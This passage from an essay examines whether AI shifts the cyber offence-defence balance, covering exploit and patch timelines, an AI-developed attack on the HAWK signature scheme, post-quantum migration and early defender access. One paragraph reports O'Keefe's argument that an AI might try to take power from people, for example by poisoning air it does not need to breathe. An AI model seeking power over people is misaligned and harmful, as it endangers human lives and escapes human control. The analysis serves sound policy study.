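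Attempts succeed far more often if only the attacker becomes faster. With ten layers and λτ equal to 1, about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. If only the attacker doubles its speed, about one in 150 succeeds, and the defender would need ten more layers to restore the original odds.

These results depend on the layers failing independently. An attacker who steals an administrator's password may get past several layers at once, and Lohn notes that a service open to the internet may have few layers. Extra layers also slow down users. But defenders can partly control relative speed by limiting how fast data leaves a network or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that computer conflict favors defense and nine that it favors offense, and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

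### Exploitation in days, patches in weeks

Software security offers the best current evidence on how AI changes these windows. An organisation's window opens when attackers start using a flaw in its software and closes when the organisation installs the patch.

Estimates differ widely on how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it is disclosed. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, takes that figure from a report by the security company Rapid7 on the third quarter of 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. The median gap between a flaw's publication and its confirmed use was 272 days, and only 23 percent of the gaps were a week or less.

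The two figures differ partly because Heaton's covers the entire catalogue, which began in 2021 and includes many flaws that were already old. Heaton's also counts to the date when officials confirmed an attack, which may be long after the first one. Rapid7's figure is therefore a better guide to how fast attackers move now. Heaton's shows that old flaws remain useful to attackers for years.

Defenders are slower to patch flaws than attackers are to use them. The telecommunications company Verizon examined more than 13,000 organisations for its yearly study of security breaches. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, and that the share of flaws in the government catalogue that organisations fully fixed fell from 38 percent to 26. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were already using (Poireault,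 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If attackers begin using a flaw after a week, an organisation that takes 43 days to patch it is exposed for about five weeks.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Verizon announced that AI was shrinking the time for defence "from months to mere hours", according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. But Verizon's data ended in October 2025, so the AI advances of 2026 cannot explain the slower patching, as CPO Magazine points out. A heavier workload probably explains part of it, since the median number of catalogued flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

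More recently, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. So far AI seems to have helped discovery more. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a July 2026 finding by the security company VulnCheck that attackers had used 1 percent of the flaws discovered by AI. That is encouraging, but many of those flaws were probably new, and Heaton's figures suggest that attackers may still exploit them.

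AI can also reduce the time defenders have. Developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, often keep a flaw secret while they prepare the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found such a flaw from a rough idea of what it involved, before the patch was public. An attacker who hears only a rumour of a flaw could therefore find and exploit it before the patch is released.

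Defenders do best when they repair a flaw before anyone can use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how Google used AI to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it before releasing the software, so attackers had no window in which to exploit it.

Murphy and Stone doubt that most organisations will benefit as much. A faster patch helps only the businesses that install it, and in a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many of these businesses have been safe largely because attacking them took too much skilled labour to be worthwhile. If an attack costs $10,000 and brings in $2,000 on average, nobody has a financial reason to make it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable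 even though the target's defences have not changed.

### Codes that take years to replace

The gap between discovery and replacement is longest in cryptography. The codes that protect most internet traffic rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard even for such a machine. Many of these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

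*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature method that was a candidate to become a US standard. Anthropic's AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK had been open to examination since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

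HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, but according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. They could withdraw it easily because nobody was relying on it yet.

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave the next findings, a set of results about lattices, to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. The most prominent was a quantum algorithm for certain problems of the kind behind two US standards already coming into use, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The work the algorithm needs grows with the size of the problem, but much more slowly than experts had believed possible.

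CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published two weeks later, found that the algorithm does not break either standard. Even against their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, more than the best earlier attacks need and far beyond any conceivable computer. The algorithm's advantage also appears as each component gets larger, whereas the standards become more secure by adding components of a fixed size. But the panel expected improved attacks in the near future and could not say whether these would reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

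NIST (2026), which sets the US standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The panel also advised against delay, because a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires would break the older codes.

Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports that US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to make that move for how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. The standards date from August 2024, so the move is due to take more than seven years, and NIST said in October that the deadlines "leave little margin". Google and Microsoft aim to finish in 2029. These goals are ambitious, since the industry group SAFECode says that replacing a single algorithm has usually taken ten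 years or more.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the guidance by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), helps explain why the work is slow. Network protocols, software libraries, hardware, the systems that issue digital certificates, and the applications that use them must all change. A bank cannot switch until its suppliers have. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. That equipment would have to be replaced, so its users would get the new software no sooner than the new hardware.

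No window has opened here by the definition used for weapons, because nobody is known to have used a quantum computer to break codes in service. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes a joint statement by US agencies that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. Defenders still have a head start, but it is smaller than it seems because an opponent can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has the means. If a recorded message sent with an old code in 2030 has to stay secret until 2040, a quantum computer built in 2038 could expose it.

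If someone found a practical attack on ML-KEM, organisations would have to repeat part of this work. The panel therefore recommended combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems that can switch quickly between methods. This costs more at the start but shortens the deployment stage, which AI has sped up least.

### Does the balance ever change for long?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will give attackers a large advantage, because earlier technologies did not. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, yet computer attacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The share of the world's population killed in war shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013. He tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker also has to defend itself. A country that invents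 a dangerous weapon must expect others to copy it, so it has good reason to find a defence.

Another argument for stability is that defenders spend more when they have more to lose. The essay *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives a hypothetical case in which $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would pay for any defence that works and costs less than its carriers. This is a good reason to expect a defence eventually, if one is possible, but the carriers would be exposed until it was built.

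Cullen O'Keefe argued in a 2024 reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, that a temporary advantage can be enough. A conquered state gains nothing if the conqueror's weapons become obsolete a few years later. An attacker that expects its advantage to fade also has more reason to act soon. O'Keefe was mainly concerned with an AI that might try to take power from people. Tabarrok's explanation for stability might not apply to such an AI, because it might not need a defence against its own weapons. For example, poisoned air would not harm an AI that does not need to breathe.

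O'Keefe also objected to using war deaths as a measure of the balance, because a strong defence can make a war longer and deadlier, as it did in the First World War. He added that the worst wars have killed a growing share of the world's population. A reader replied that this may only show that wars now involve more of the world at once.

O'Keefe is right about the measure, because a trend over six centuries can reveal little about windows that last months or a few years. The history of weapons gives some support to both writers on whether a temporary advantage is enough. Germany lost both world wars despite opening many of the windows described above. The atomic bomb is the clearest example on the other side. Japan surrendered nine days after the first one fell on a city, although the Soviet Union's entry into the war also influenced the decision.

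A faster pace of attack would make O'Keefe's concern more serious. If each open window gave an attacker an independent 5 percent chance of a decisive success, eight windows would give it a 34 percent chance of at least one. The defender would be in more danger even if each window were shorter than those of the past.

### Giving defenders a head start

One proposal is to let defenders use a new AI system before attackers can. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the members and reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's models also found several serious flaws in the Firefox web browser, which Mozilla then patched.

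The value of a head start depends on how quickly the defence can be deployed. In the earlier example, AI cut the window to 0.6 months for software that updates itself, so three months of early access would close it before the first attack. With the same head start, software that people install by hand would still leave a window of 3.6 months, and a physical defence would leave one of 15.6 months. A few weeks' notice would do little to speed up a change of codes that takes seven years, but it would give experts time to check the mathematics.

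Early access is also hard to keep exclusive. In a larger programme, more people could leak what they learn, and the case Schneier describes suggests that even a vague leak could be enough to end that exclusivity. Another developer's model may find the same flaws before the head start is over. Releasing a patch can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software and then attack anyone who has not updated.

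Another objection is that the first organisations to gain access tend to be large technology companies, which already have strong security teams, while a hospital running old software may need more help. This matters more for software that an organisation wrote for itself, which no outside company will repair, than for a product like Firefox, where millions of people benefit when its maker fixes it. A private developer also has to decide who counts as a defender, which is hard because a company or government that can find flaws in its own systems can also find them in other people's.

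AI can also find flaws faster than defenders can repair them. If a team can repair ten flaws a month and AI finds thirty, the list of unrepaired flaws grows by twenty a month, and a leak of that list would be very useful to an attacker. Early access will therefore probably help most when it comes with engineers to write and test the repairs and a way to install them automatically.
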